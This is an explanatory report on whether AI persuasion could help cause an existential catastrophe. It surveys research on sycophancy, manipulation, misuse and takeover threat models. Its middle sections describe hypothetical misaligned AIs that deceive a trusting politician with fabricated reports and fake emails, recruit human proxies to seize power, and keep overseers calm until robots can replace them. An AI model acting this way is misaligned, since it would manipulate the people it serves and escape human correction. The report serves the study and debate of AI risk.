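# Could AI influence over human thought threaten humanity's long-run future?

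## What the question asks and the terms it uses

AI persuasion means changing people's beliefs, wishes or actions through communication with artificial intelligence. Examples include a chatbot that talks a smoker into quitting, a political campaign that sends machine-written messages, and a companion app that users come to rely on for advice about everything. Most writing on the subject deals with familiar harms such as scams and propaganda. A smaller body of work, largely by AI safety researchers and philosophers, concerns whether such influence could help cause a catastrophe from which humanity would never recover. Some of these writers rank AI persuasion among the most serious dangers from AI. Critics reply that people are hard to reach and even harder to persuade, and that societies adapt to new means of persuasion.

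### How a chatbot comes to persuade

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In pre-training, developers run an enormous quantity of text through a network of adjustable numbers and repeatedly adjust the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it is not yet much use to someone with a question. Developers then shape how it behaves through post-training. They give it examples of good answers, and in reinforcement learning from human feedback they also have people judge its replies, then adjust the numbers to make replies like the well-rated ones more likely. When a user types a question, the model draws on the conversation so far to produce a reply fragment by fragment, and it can explain a tax rule or comment on a marriage this way.

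This procedure can produce a persuasive machine even if nobody wants one. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) point out that the training text contains a great deal of writing meant to persuade, along with little-known facts that can support an argument. The ratings add to the problem because raters can only reward what looks good to them, and a reply that flatters or sounds certain may look better than a correct one. One result is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that draws on experts from more than 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that such training may reward models for manipulating their users. They also cite studies in which products tuned for engagement, including some companion apps, fostered psychological dependence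 or reinforced harmful beliefs.

AI can change a person's beliefs without its developer intending it to. In an early case from 2022, Google asked its engineer Blake Lemoine to check whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. During the conversations, Lemoine became convinced that the model was sentient, and he went public after his supervisor dismissed the idea. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, stress that Google did not want to convince him of this. They therefore define AI persuasion by its effect on users' beliefs, regardless of intent. This definition separates whether a system influences people from whether the system, or anyone else, is trying to influence them.

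### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication, whether by fair or unfair means. Jones and Bergen use the word this broadly partly because a person or model instructed to change somebody's mind will probably mix sound arguments with unsound ones. They add that the target must be able to resist, at least in principle. This condition excludes a robot pointing a gun at someone, an example from *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026). Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, otherwise defines persuasion very broadly, including lies, emotional pressure, and changes in what people pay attention to or expect of one another. Changed expectations can matter a good deal. For example, a general may join a coup simply because he has come to believe that the other generals will.

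Manipulation is a narrower term, which Bengio and colleagues describe as influencing someone towards a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. They contrast it with rational persuasion, which uses honest argument and leaves people with beliefs they authentically endorse, but they concede that researchers disagree about how to separate the two in practice. Some writers use the word "persuasion" only for the honest kind. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, the Oxford academic Felix Simon (2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. "AI is persuasive" is therefore a milder claim when Simon makes it than when Linch does.

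The line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw. In an invented example, a woman asks an AI assistant whether she should support a new reservoir near her town. The assistant replies that the reservoir would end summer water shortages and create 300 jobs, and that independent engineers consider the dam safe. All of this is true, and she could verify each claim, but the reply omits that the water would cover forty homes and that bills would rise for a decade. This looks like rational persuasion because she has reasoned from evidence to a conclusion. But she does not know what the reply left out, and this lack of full awareness is a mark of manipulation.

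Every answer leaves something out, so asking for the whole truth does not settle the question. The reason the reply left out those particular facts seems to matter, but a reader can't tell the reason from the text alone. The water company may have paid for the slant, the model may have been agreeing with the woman because she had sounded keen, or the omission may have been an accident. Jones and Bergen say there may be no clear line when facts are used selectively, and Linch also counts a misleading selection of true facts as persuasion.

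So AI influence could be dangerous even if everything the AI says is true. Binder (2026) goes further in *Persuasion as Market Making*, arguing that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that really is in their interest and show them true evidence of it. A capable enough system could look for actions that benefit both the user and itself, or its owner, and recommend only those. Each recommendation would be sound, but the overall pattern would serve the system or its owner.

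### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Following the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), this report defines an existential catastrophe as the permanent destruction of most of humanity's potential. Extinction would qualify, as would a worldwide collapse of civilisation with no recovery. Ord also includes an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible form that nobody can escape. This is the outcome that influence over belief could bring about most directly. Such influence would not itself kill billions of people, though it might help bring to power someone, or something, that would. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) gives the example of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. She notes that even people who doubt that early human extinction would be so bad are likely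 to count such a takeover as an existential catastrophe.

"Permanent" is the hardest part of the definition to establish. Greaves imagines someone judging, soon after an AI-assisted dictatorship has taken over the world, whether an existential catastrophe has happened. If an existential catastrophe is an event that actually destroys most of the future's value, that person cannot be certain, because the dictatorship may turn out to be short-lived. Greaves also considers a definition on which an event qualifies if it sharply lowers the future's expected value. Under either definition, the relevant evidence is about how hard it would be to recover.

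Most of what people fear from persuasive AI would not threaten humanity's long-run future. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to empty a pensioner's account does grave harm, and a foreign government that swings an election does more, but banks can tighten their checks and voters can vote the winner out at the next election. Ord does not count even a new dark age as a threat of this kind, so long as humanity's potential survives it.

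Lesser harms can still matter as existential risk factors, which do not themselves end humanity's prospects but make an existential catastrophe more likely. Linch's example is that people who have come to believe false things may handle the arrival of superhuman AI worse. A swung election could also become a risk factor if the winner abolished elections or scrapped the controls on a dangerous technology. In such cases, a separate argument is needed to show how the lesser harm could lead to a permanent one.

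### Who steers

Influence over people could contribute to such an outcome in different ways, which are easiest to tell apart by who, if anyone, is directing the influence.

The AI itself could be the one directing the influence. An AI system is misaligned when its goals or behaviour conflict with what its developers or users intend. Misalignment can be trivial, as when a chatbot praises a bad poem because raters liked praise. A catastrophe of this kind would require a machine agenda, which is a goal that an AI system pursues though neither its developer nor its user gave it. Such a system might persuade people to give it money or access, or to leave it switched on. This could end in loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems on matters that decide their future. If the AI systems themselves then hold decisive power, this is called AI takeover.

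An AI that influences human thought would probably resemble a trusted adviser more than a pushy salesman, as the online essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* proposes. Users will generally benefit from believing the AI, so the question is whether they notice the occasional answer that is wrong.

Philosophers disagree about whether AI models have wishes as people do, but talking about an AI's goals need not imply that they do. Jones and Bergen suggest looking at causes and patterns instead. A model may produce persuasive text because its pre-training data contained such text, because training rewarded persuasion, or because the user's instructions called for it. They use "strategic deception" to describe cases where a system that can give true answers selectively gives misleading ones when rewards or instructions favour them. An experimenter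 can test for this without deciding whether the model believes anything.

People could also use persuasive AI to steer what others think. A government, company or political movement might do this to win power or spread an ideology, and then make its position impossible to challenge. Jones and Bergen class the intentional use of AI to cause harm as misuse. The AI in this scenario can be perfectly obedient, so making AI systems follow their owners' wishes more faithfully would not help and could make things worse.

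AI could also change what people believe without anyone steering the change. In this scenario, many companies each tune a product to please its users or hold their attention, millions of people take advice from the same few models, and beliefs drift in a direction no one chose. Linch calls part of this "metastrategic" persuasion, where the optimisation happens a level above the conversation. For example, a sycophantic model may have no plan for its user, but training has favoured the dispositions that win approval, and those dispositions sway people. Burtell and Woodside warn that highly persuasive AI, once it is everywhere, could change the information environment so much that it contributes to a loss of human control over the future. Drift in beliefs can also form part of gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human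 participation.

Real events could combine these cases. A ruling party might govern through AI advisers and then find that it can no longer overrule them. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Depending on the case, people would look for hidden goals in the AI, hidden sponsors behind it, or bad incentives in the market that produces it.

### How persuasive is "superhuman"?

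Claims about "superhuman" persuasion need a scale. Linch, in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), offers four tiers and calls them crude:

- **Median human**: an ordinary person trying to bring someone round.
- **Median professional**: a typical practitioner at the task in question, such as a salesperson making a sale or a diplomat in a negotiation.
- **Peak human**: the best there are, for instance Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, or Bill Clinton discussing politics in person.
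- **Superhuman**: clearly better than the best human persuaders on several important dimensions.

A politician noticeably more persuasive than Clinton would meet Linch's definition of superhuman persuasion. Linch explicitly does not require inputs that hijack human thought or arguments that nobody could resist. History suggests that people of roughly Clinton's ability can already influence a great many others.

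The scale's weakness is that it ranks very different skills together. A system could be the best persuader in the world over ten minutes of text and still be poor at building a movement over ten years, so where today's AI belongs depends on which skill is meant. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers in text conversation. On that evidence, Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls frontier models superhuman on paper. Linch, considering the same experiments, places AI between the professional and the peak human in laboratory settings, but only between the median human and the professional in the wider world. Much of the difference between these judgments comes from how wide a range of persuasion each writer means to cover.

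### Four disputes of fact

One dispute is about how strong AI's influence on human thought is and how much stronger it could get. Binder thinks a sufficiently intelligent model would probably be well above human level at persuasion even if it used only honest persuasion. Bengio and colleagues list reasons for doubt: outside the laboratory, people can lose something by changing their minds, and competing sources may dilute the effect of any one source.

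Another question is whether the influence reaches people in ordinary life. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive. Tadepalli looked for the effects one would expect from the experiments and concluded that they had not appeared. Both arguments are stronger for AI as an advertiser or campaigner than for AI as an adviser, because people who open a chatbot to ask a question have already given it their attention.

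The story in which AI steers depends on whether AI systems have agendas. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, ask whether language models will try to persuade people when nobody has told them to. Evidence that they do would not settle whether they have a stable goal. The other two stories could be true even if no AI system had ever had an agenda.

The last dispute, whether harm could be permanent despite society's defences, applies to every route. The strength of AI's influence matters least here, because a weak influence that lasted for generations and eroded people's ability to notice and correct it could do more lasting damage than a strong one that provoked a backlash within a year. Researchers worry most about value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that later reflection can no longer change it. Past propaganda states have fallen, which counts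 against permanence. But foreign rivals and domestic dissenters brought them down, and part of the dispute is whether AI would eliminate both.

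## The case that an AI with its own goals could gain control by influencing people

An AI system could take control of humanity's future mainly by influencing people if five premises hold:

1. The AI has a goal opposed to human interests.
2. Human cooperation is useful for reaching that goal.
3. The AI can win enough of that cooperation.
4. People do not notice and correct this in time.
5. The power the AI gains is decisive.

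The argument depends on all five premises. Someone who gives each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about 59%, while someone who gives each 50% should give it about 3%. People who disagree only moderately about each premise can therefore disagree widely about whether the danger is serious. Greater capability would also make some premises more likely and others less likely, because a more capable AI would be better at winning people over and escaping notice but would need people less.

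### What each premise needs

The first premise requires an AI whose goal lasts across many conversations, and probably across many copies of the model. A chatbot that sometimes misleads people does not satisfy it, because scattered bad answers do not amount to a campaign. The goal need not be malicious. An AI trying to finish a project of its own could come into conflict with people because they might switch it off.

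Researchers disagree about whether future AI systems will have their own goals. Grace (2022), who is looking for holes in the wider argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives three reasons to expect superhuman AI to be goal-directed. Goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable, training may produce it by accident, and systems that are slightly goal-directed may become more so over time. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) are much more confident in *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They think superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, is very likely to pursue goals and very likely to pursue the wrong ones. But an AI that has to work through people is probably weaker than that, so their confidence may not apply to it. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026),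 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, point to AI agents that hacked companies and tricked people in 2026, though an AI could do this without having a lasting goal.

The second premise is easier to grant. As Tadepalli points out, an AI that cannot yet act in the world on its own could convince humans to act for it. It might want them to keep it running, give it more computing power, or do physical work. How much help it needs depends on the plan. Governing a country takes the cooperation of millions, but other plans might need very few people. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a scenario in which an AI designs a microscopic machine, emails orders for the DNA to commercial laboratories, and needs just one person to mix the vials that arrive. The AI could pay, blackmail or fool that person.

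What counts as "enough" cooperation in the third premise depends on what the AI is trying to do. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that AI can beat expert persuaders in a single conversation, but a helper in a takeover might have to stay loyal for years and run real risks. Simon doubts that persuasive ability easily produces that kind of influence. Binder suggests a way around some of this difficulty by comparing a persuader to a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy shares from any seller and sell them to any buyer. Both the firm and its customers benefit from every trade. An AI that recruited helpers through similar bargains would have to hide only the bargains' combined effect.

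There is some experimental evidence on the fourth premise. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed they were talking to a person and others to a chatbot, but a language model wrote all the replies and tried to move everyone away from their starting view. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more. This is a reason to worry about how alert people will be, but few people have much at stake in when they exercise. Someone whose job or country was at risk might argue much harder, and could also check the facts elsewhere.

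The phrase "in time" also matters in the fourth premise, which fails if people discover the deception a year late but can still switch the system off.

The fifth premise separates a takeover from ordinary corruption. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "decisive strategic advantage" as a position strong enough for overwhelming military and economic dominance over the rest of the world. Writers usually imagine an actor reaching it through new weapons and automated research, not through talk. The paper also describes a school of thought that expects AI to replace much human work, and perhaps to manipulate people on a large scale, without overturning the existing economic and political order. Someone who holds this view could accept the first four premises and reject the fifth. They would see a manipulative AI as something like a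 very effective corrupt lobby that the public could eventually get rid of.

### From Bostrom to Linch

The best-known early version of this idea is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He listed six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic production. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. Linch's definition of superhuman persuasion is far less demanding, since a politician clearly better than Bill Clinton could meet it.

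In Bostrom's main story, researchers build an AI that learns to improve itself and becomes vastly more intelligent than they are. It starts preparing in secret for a takeover only after this. Social manipulation is useful at this stage because the AI may need to persuade its keepers to connect it to the internet, or recruit people to do physical tasks. Once it no longer needs secrecy, it acts openly. Bostrom also mentioned takeovers that work by hijacking politics or biasing the flow of information, but he thought these might be needlessly slow for a machine that could build its own infrastructure.

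The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a similarly large gain in power. Bostrom had compared people facing a superintelligence to a mouse facing a human being, and Davis asked what would follow if the right comparison was a mouse facing an elephant. Elephants have much bigger brains than mice but do not rule them. The possibility of persuasion partly answers Davis, because power over a society consists largely of other people's cooperation, and an AI that could obtain this cooperation would not have to turn its intelligence into physical force. But this answer assumes that greater intelligence makes an AI better at winning people over, and Davis's objection applies to that step too.

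Twelve years later, Linch gave persuasion a more central role in the December 2026 essay *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, arguing that AI persuasion could soon far exceed peak human ability and that many of the most likely and earliest paths to an AI takeover would rely heavily on it. Linch ranks persuasion among the most important capabilities to worry about, while many people in AI safety treat it as one of many things to track. The link to the earliest paths makes sense because an AI that cannot yet run laboratories, factories or armies by itself has to work through the people who do.

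Most of Linch's essay predates a November 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. After that report and other forecasts of rapid progress, Linch came to think that superhuman persuasion was somewhat less likely to be developed or deployed before fully automated AI research. Linch still thinks much of the essay's analysis points in the right direction, but now leans towards treating a pause in AI development as a greater priority.

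This weakens the claim about the earliest routes more than "somewhat" might suggest. Persuasion matters most in a period when AI is very good at influencing people but still depends on them for nearly everything else. If AI can do all of AI research first, that period may be short or may never come, and events would look more like Bostrom's scenario, in which research ability produces the other abilities. People would still own the data centres and decide which systems to deploy, so a misaligned AI would have reason to keep them calm. But keeping people calm while they carry out their existing plans is much easier than persuading them to hand over control of a country.

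### The adviser who is nearly always right

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives an example of how an AI might exploit trust it has earned. A busy politician relies on an AI that aims to convince her, falsely, that her longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. She takes its warnings seriously because she once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and her state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. Her approval rating collapsed, and the AI spent hours helping her recover.

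Now the AI tells her about the adviser in its usual helpful tone. Over the following month, other evidence seems to confirm the story. Her chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work and is leaving a lot to his own AI. A think tank publishes a report that an AI fabricated, with convincing graphs on how bad his foreign policy advice has been. Her inbox fills with emails about the issue he told her to ignore, some from people who do not exist. When she asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI gives her the weakest counterarguments. By the end she may have half a dozen apparently separate sources that all lead back to the same AI.

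Trust alone would give the AI some of the influence it would need to gain control. In a made-up example, an AI makes 1,000 claims to a politician in a year, one of which is a lie, and her staff check 20 at random. The chance that they check the lie is 2%. The real chance would be higher, because people don't check at random. Most politicians would look into an accusation against a trusted colleague before acting on it.

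The AI's control over the evidence therefore matters more than its record. The politician looks into the accusation using documents the AI has chosen, summarised or invented, and little happens afterwards to correct her. The repair bill would have exposed a lie about the infrastructure, but she may never find out that an adviser she dismissed was loyal. This kind of deception should work best on questions where events don't quickly reveal the truth, including many about people's motives and long-term policy.

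The essay makes some strong assumptions. Its AIs outperform humans at every job that can be done remotely and make AI research a hundred times faster. To explore a bad case, it also assumes that developers struggle to train the dishonesty away and that different models work together. Even then, the author expects that such an AI could convince people only of things slightly outside accepted opinion, not that one plus one is three. As evidence that officials will give AI the necessary access, the essay cites US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 announcement that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network. The announcement shows that AI is reaching people in power, but not that they defer to it.

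The blogger Dynomight, whose post the essay summarises in a footnote, used to be less worried about AI persuasion and changed position for similar reasons. The deciding point was that an AI would have plenty of time with people and a lot of their trust. Dynomight listed five points that the earlier view had got wrong: people are very persuadable, the AI would be everywhere, it could be entirely honest and candid, opting out would be painful, and everyone else would be using it. The last two help explain why the politician cannot protect herself just by being suspicious. If her rivals take excellent advice from AI and she double-checks everything, she will be slower than they are and may lose her seat to one of them.

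A reader of the essay objected that human advisers are often misaligned too. Technical experts exaggerate the threats from their own field and bring in their political biases, and politicians trust them too much or too little. This causes problems, but it has not been deadly to democracies. The reader expected AI advisers to cause roughly similar problems unless events became so hard to understand that leaders had to defer to AI on a massive scale. The reader also asked what an AI could convince people of that would be catastrophic and that ordinary advisers would not already have convinced them of.

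The author replied that human advisers have found it hard to influence many decision-makers at once, and that the people they advise have still done most of the important thinking about whether to believe them. An AI might advise people, assist them and summarise their documents, and so take over much of that thinking. The author had no particular guess about which belief would be catastrophic, but suggested that many decisions that were not disastrous individually might be disastrous in combination. The reader then accepted that people would be strongly tempted to defer to AIs this capable, but thought it odd to call the problem persuasion.

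The objection seems right about an AI that is one adviser among several. Human advisers' biases partly cancel out, since a general and a treasury official exaggerate different dangers and each has an interest in correcting the other. That protection disappears if the general, the treasury official and the politician all get their briefings from the same model, because its errors would bias all three in the same direction. It is unclear whether competing AIs would expose one another's lies. The reply to the objection therefore holds only once a few systems do most of the advising and leaders have largely stopped checking them.

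A more serious gap is the lack of an example of a catastrophic belief. If a politician wrongly sacks an adviser, her successor can correct the mistake, so this case does not by itself support the fifth premise. The most plausible examples involve decisions about AI itself. A government might drop a safety test, give a system authority over other systems, or push out the official most sceptical of it, who could be the adviser in the example. Each step would make the next mistake harder to correct.

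The disagreement over the word "persuasion" also matters in practice. Under a broad definition, an AI that gains influence because people defer to it is still persuading them. But this influence comes from the AI's track record, its access and its position between people and their information, so we would learn little about the danger by testing how well a model argues with strangers.

### Backing ambitious people

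An AI could also gain power through people who want power for themselves. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes an AI that helps a group of ambitious people and puts more effort into those who make progress. It might write one person's speeches, plan another's campaign and introduce a third to donors. Many would welcome the help, and they would not need to share the AI's goal or even know that it had one.

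The essay cites human precedents as evidence that this could work. Lenin and Hitler each took over a state, and twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build whatever their armies needed, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb. An AI with similar power behind the scenes could order people to build the infrastructure it would need to do without them, and modern AI surveillance would make them easier to control.

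The obvious difficulty is that other people want power too. The essay grew out of an argument with a friend who held that there is "mostly an efficient market for power". In an efficient financial market, traders quickly seize any easy profit. In politics, ambitious people have likewise already taken the easy opportunities, and anyone who starts to gain too much power provokes resistance. A hacker may be able to take over a computer in a moment, but when someone tries to take over a society, people notice that something strange is happening and react.

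The author answers that this market has often failed in troubled times. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opening, and an AI could also wait for one. It could also help to destabilise a society, as revolutionaries have tried to do. The author doubts that political success is all luck, because Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out, and few people have such explicit ambitions.

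This last argument is weaker than it seems. Nearly everyone who tries to become a dictator wants power very much, including the many who fail, so we can't infer much from the winners' ambition about how far they could steer events. If seizing power were a general skill, we might expect some people to have done it several times in quite different political settings, but there are few examples in history. The portfolio is a better answer, since an AI that backs a hundred people can succeed even if ninety-nine of them fail. But if each of the hundred had an independent 1% chance of exposing the scheme, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63%. The AI could reduce this risk by telling its proxies nothing, but it would then have less control over what they did.

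The author thinks the heads of leading AI companies would be the most obvious targets. They tend to expect good things from AI, especially AI they helped create. An AI that influenced such a company could gain enormous reach, because the company's models write code that runs almost everywhere and talk to a large part of the world's population. The essay also points to people who have harmed their own lives under a chatbot's influence as proof that AI systems can already win human followers. The author concedes that these people are probably more mentally ill than average. Someone who abandons a career because a chatbot has told him he is a genius is also very different from someone who can quietly run a company for the chatbot's benefit.

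*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, if superintelligence arrives this century and AI reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes led by the head of an AI company account for only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. These are largely gut estimates, and they assume obedient AI, so they are not odds of an AI takeover. But a company leader secretly guided by an AI would face much the same obstacle. Resistance should work better against outsiders trying to gain power than against someone who already commands the police and the army.

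In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar (2025) note that an AI takeover and a coup by a small group using AI have similar threat models, differing mainly in whom the AI seizes power for. They suggest that a person who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the United States, or in whichever country led in superhuman AI. An AI working through a human proxy could follow the same plan. However, the proxy might stop listening to the AI after winning, as dictators have sometimes done with people who helped them. A human plotter using obedient AI would not face this problem. To hold decisive power itself, the AI would have to remain indispensable to the new ruler, or get what it needed before they fell out.

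### Ruling while still needing people

Suppose that an AI comes to run a country through its advice or its proxies, but still needs human workers to keep essential services running. A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asked what the AI would do with this power, and how the result would differ from a company's chief executive imposing a set of values on everyone. Another reader answered that the AI would convince people that AI alignment had been solved, speed up the deployment of robots that could run civilisation by themselves, and only then take over.

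An AI that depended on human labour could still hold power. No dictator has been able to run a country alone, and plenty have ruled until they died. But dependence would make the AI's power easier to take back, because workers can strike, soldiers can change sides, and engineers can cut the electricity to a data centre. The AI would need to keep enough of these people on its side for as long as it depended on them, which is much harder than winning them over once.

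If the AI waited for robots, it would have the advantage of needing to ask little of anyone. Companies and governments already want robots that can do more work, so the AI would mostly have to keep people from becoming alarmed. As the second reader pointed out, robots would probably spread in much the same way if alignment really had been solved. The public could not tell a trustworthy AI from a patient, dishonest one by watching factories being built, and would have to rely on tests of the AI itself.

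In this version, however, the AI would gain control mainly through the robots. Persuasion would delay human intervention until they were ready, and people could use that time to look for signs of a hidden goal. Faster automation would shorten both the time people had to catch the AI and the time it needed to keep persuading them.

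## The case that people using persuasive AI could damage society's judgement

Persuasive AI could do lasting damage even if no AI system ever has goals of its own. Political parties, companies, governments and religious movements already work hard at changing minds, and AI could make them much better at it. If they all used it on the public, society might get worse at working out what is true and agreeing on what to do, just when it had to handle dangerous new technology.

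### Kokotajlo's persuasion tools

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became the lead author of the AI scenario *AI 2027*, set out this worry in a 2020 essay, two years before ChatGPT. He described six kinds of "persuasion tool". Analysers test messages on different audiences, as campaigns already do with focus groups. Feeders choose what people see, like a social media feed. Chatbots talk to the target directly, while coaches tell a human persuader what to say next. The last two are drugs that make people suggestible and inputs crafted to make the target adopt a belief or switch sides. Kokotajlo thought such inputs probably wouldn't work on people but might work on AI systems, because an attacker could steal a copy of an AI and experiment on it until something worked.

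Defences against persuasion improve too, so the argument needs a reason to expect the tools to improve faster. Kokotajlo pointed out that the balance has shifted before, perhaps with the printing press and radio, and that persuasion doesn't require AI that can do everything a person can. His most interesting reason was feedback. People have learned to resist old propaganda partly because propagandists were slow to learn what worked. A human persuader who tries a subtle approach on a few dozen people may never learn why it failed, but a system with access to millions of conversations could discover that a certain kind of person rejects an argument today and goes along with it next week.

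He also thought small improvements could matter, such as a 10% rise in the rate at which an idea spreads. Suppose each person who hears a slogan passes it on to one other person, and an analyser raises the average to 1.1. After twenty rounds, the slogan reaches nearly seven times as many new people per round as it otherwise would. In practice, the slogan would run out of new listeners, or a rival slogan would get the same help.

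Kokotajlo called all this speculation. He expected slow progress, better defences, and a real but not massive decline in collective judgement. He put the chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment at 5%, and he doubted that anyone could do much about it. But he thought that even a modest decline would make it harder for society to notice and solve problems with AI, and would raise the risk of war and revolution. He thought the date that matters for AI risk is the one after which it is too late to act, and that worse judgement brings that date closer.

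One reader of the essay was more hopeful, arguing that writing and radio at first served whoever controlled them, but that debate came to favour the truth as more voices joined in. Kokotajlo replied that science and business reward truth, but religion and politics do not seem to. The difference may be how quickly people face the consequences of their mistakes. A trader with false beliefs loses money within months, whereas someone who is wrong about the long-run dangers of AI may face no consequences for years, so AI policy looks more like politics.

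### Barnes on cheap company and aggressive ideologies

*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) gives a more detailed account of how persuasion could reshape a society. Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, drew heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman. She started by conceding that existing propaganda is weak. Canvassing barely changes people's politics, and only about 5% of Americans switched the party they leaned towards between 2011 and 2017. She also accepted that evolution should have made people hard to manipulate in short encounters with strangers.

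But most propaganda gets only a few minutes of anyone's week. Friends and partners probably influence people much more, and no campaign has been able to give every voter a charming, well-informed friend. AI would make this possible, through companions, tutors, therapists and assistants that people choose to spend time with. Training it to persuade could also be cheap. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute conversations. They would report their opinions after each one, and the system could learn from those reports what had worked.

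She then considered how this would affect competition between ideologies. Those that urge their followers to win converts and raise their children in the faith tend to grow, but their growth is limited because children drift away, the message changes as people pass it on, and experience contradicts false claims. An AI tutor that repeated the doctrine exactly and had an answer to every doubt would weaken these limits. An ideology's success would then depend more on how aggressively it was spread and less on whether it was true.

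People who saw this happening would want to protect their families from other groups' AI, so they would let in only material from their own side. That would also make their beliefs harder to change. At the extreme, Barnes expected either stable authoritarianism or completely isolated factions with little ability to cooperate. Kokotajlo had predicted fewer and stronger ideologies, because the biggest would have the most money and data for building tools. He later accepted a reader's suggestion that the number of ideologies might stay about the same while each became harder to leave.

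This argument's weakness is that selection takes time, especially if it works through how children are raised. Barnes herself thought the danger mattered only if AI developed fairly slowly, since companions and tutors would need several years to spread. Selection also favours an aggressive ideology only if its followers use the tools more, or better, than their rivals do. Kokotajlo noted that if everyone had equally good tools, the balance between groups might not change. But this would not prevent the isolation, because each group would still have reason to fear the others.

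Barnes proposed three tests of dangerous persuasive ability, each of which an AI would pass if it succeeded with about half of people:

| Test | What the AI achieves | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuasion | Someone who has heard that the AI may lie and fake evidence talks to it for as long as they like, and for the next few days trusts it more than other sources | 15% |
| Companion | After some months, the person has an emotional bond with the AI, which influences them as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, in whatever direction its controller chooses | 30% |
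| Assistant | The AI is so reliable on things the person can check that they prefer its advice to their friends' on things they can't, and they let it filter their news | 30% |

Each number is the chance that the ability becomes technically possible, with about $100 million of extra effort, at least a year before AI can plan strategically over long periods, not the chance of a disaster. Barnes called the numbers "very made-up". She guessed that the threat from persuasion was about ten times smaller than the threat from standard alignment failure, in which AI systems seek power for themselves. But she found it hard to separate the two, and suggested that a quarter of scenarios resembling alignment failure would involve persuasion across society. She also came to think that she had worried too much in her essay about which kind of AI would arrive first. The bigger danger might be a world where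 AI does what it is told, but persuasion still corrupts the way people reflect on their values.

### How the forecasts have fared

The technical forecasts have been much more accurate than the social ones. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year story in which AI propaganda and censorship grew rapidly and the internet had split along ideological lines by 2026. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) graded 19 of the story's 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 as entirely correct, and rated the technical claims as generally more accurate than those about society. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists the rise in AI propaganda among the predictions that failed. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo agreed that he had "basically missed" on propaganda. He had also underestimated chatbot use, expecting hundreds of millions of regular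 users by 2026 when, by his account, there were already billions.

He was less sure why his forecast had been wrong. His usual explanation was that governments and campaigns had been slow to use the technology, but he had begun to doubt it. He had also extrapolated from 2021, when he saw technology companies using their moderation rules to favour the left, but many of them have since become neutral or changed sides. He told Collier that the effect of bots could be as large as he had predicted or close to zero, because bot farm operators don't publish their results. That uncertainty is reasonable for bots, but a split internet would have been easy to see, and it did not happen.

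In a reply to Barnes, Kokotajlo described a milder future that he still thought very dangerous, in which by 2026 censorship would cost a hundredth as much and propaganda would be twice as effective. Checking this would take long-run data on both, which he said he would love to see someone collect.

In December 2021 Barnes wrote pessimistic, central and optimistic scenarios for five and ten years ahead, and the first five years are almost over. In her pessimistic scenario, authoritarian states had got technology companies to research how AI companions could spread official views. In her optimistic one, the companies only added filters to stop their chatbots from criticising the ruling party. The optimistic scenario seems closer to what a Chinese AI developer described to Collier, which was a crude layer of official positions on top of a model that otherwise reflects the same training text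 as everyone else's. Part of her central scenario has also held up well. In it, assistants learned from user feedback to flatter people's existing opinions, which is close to the sycophancy that Bengio and colleagues describe.

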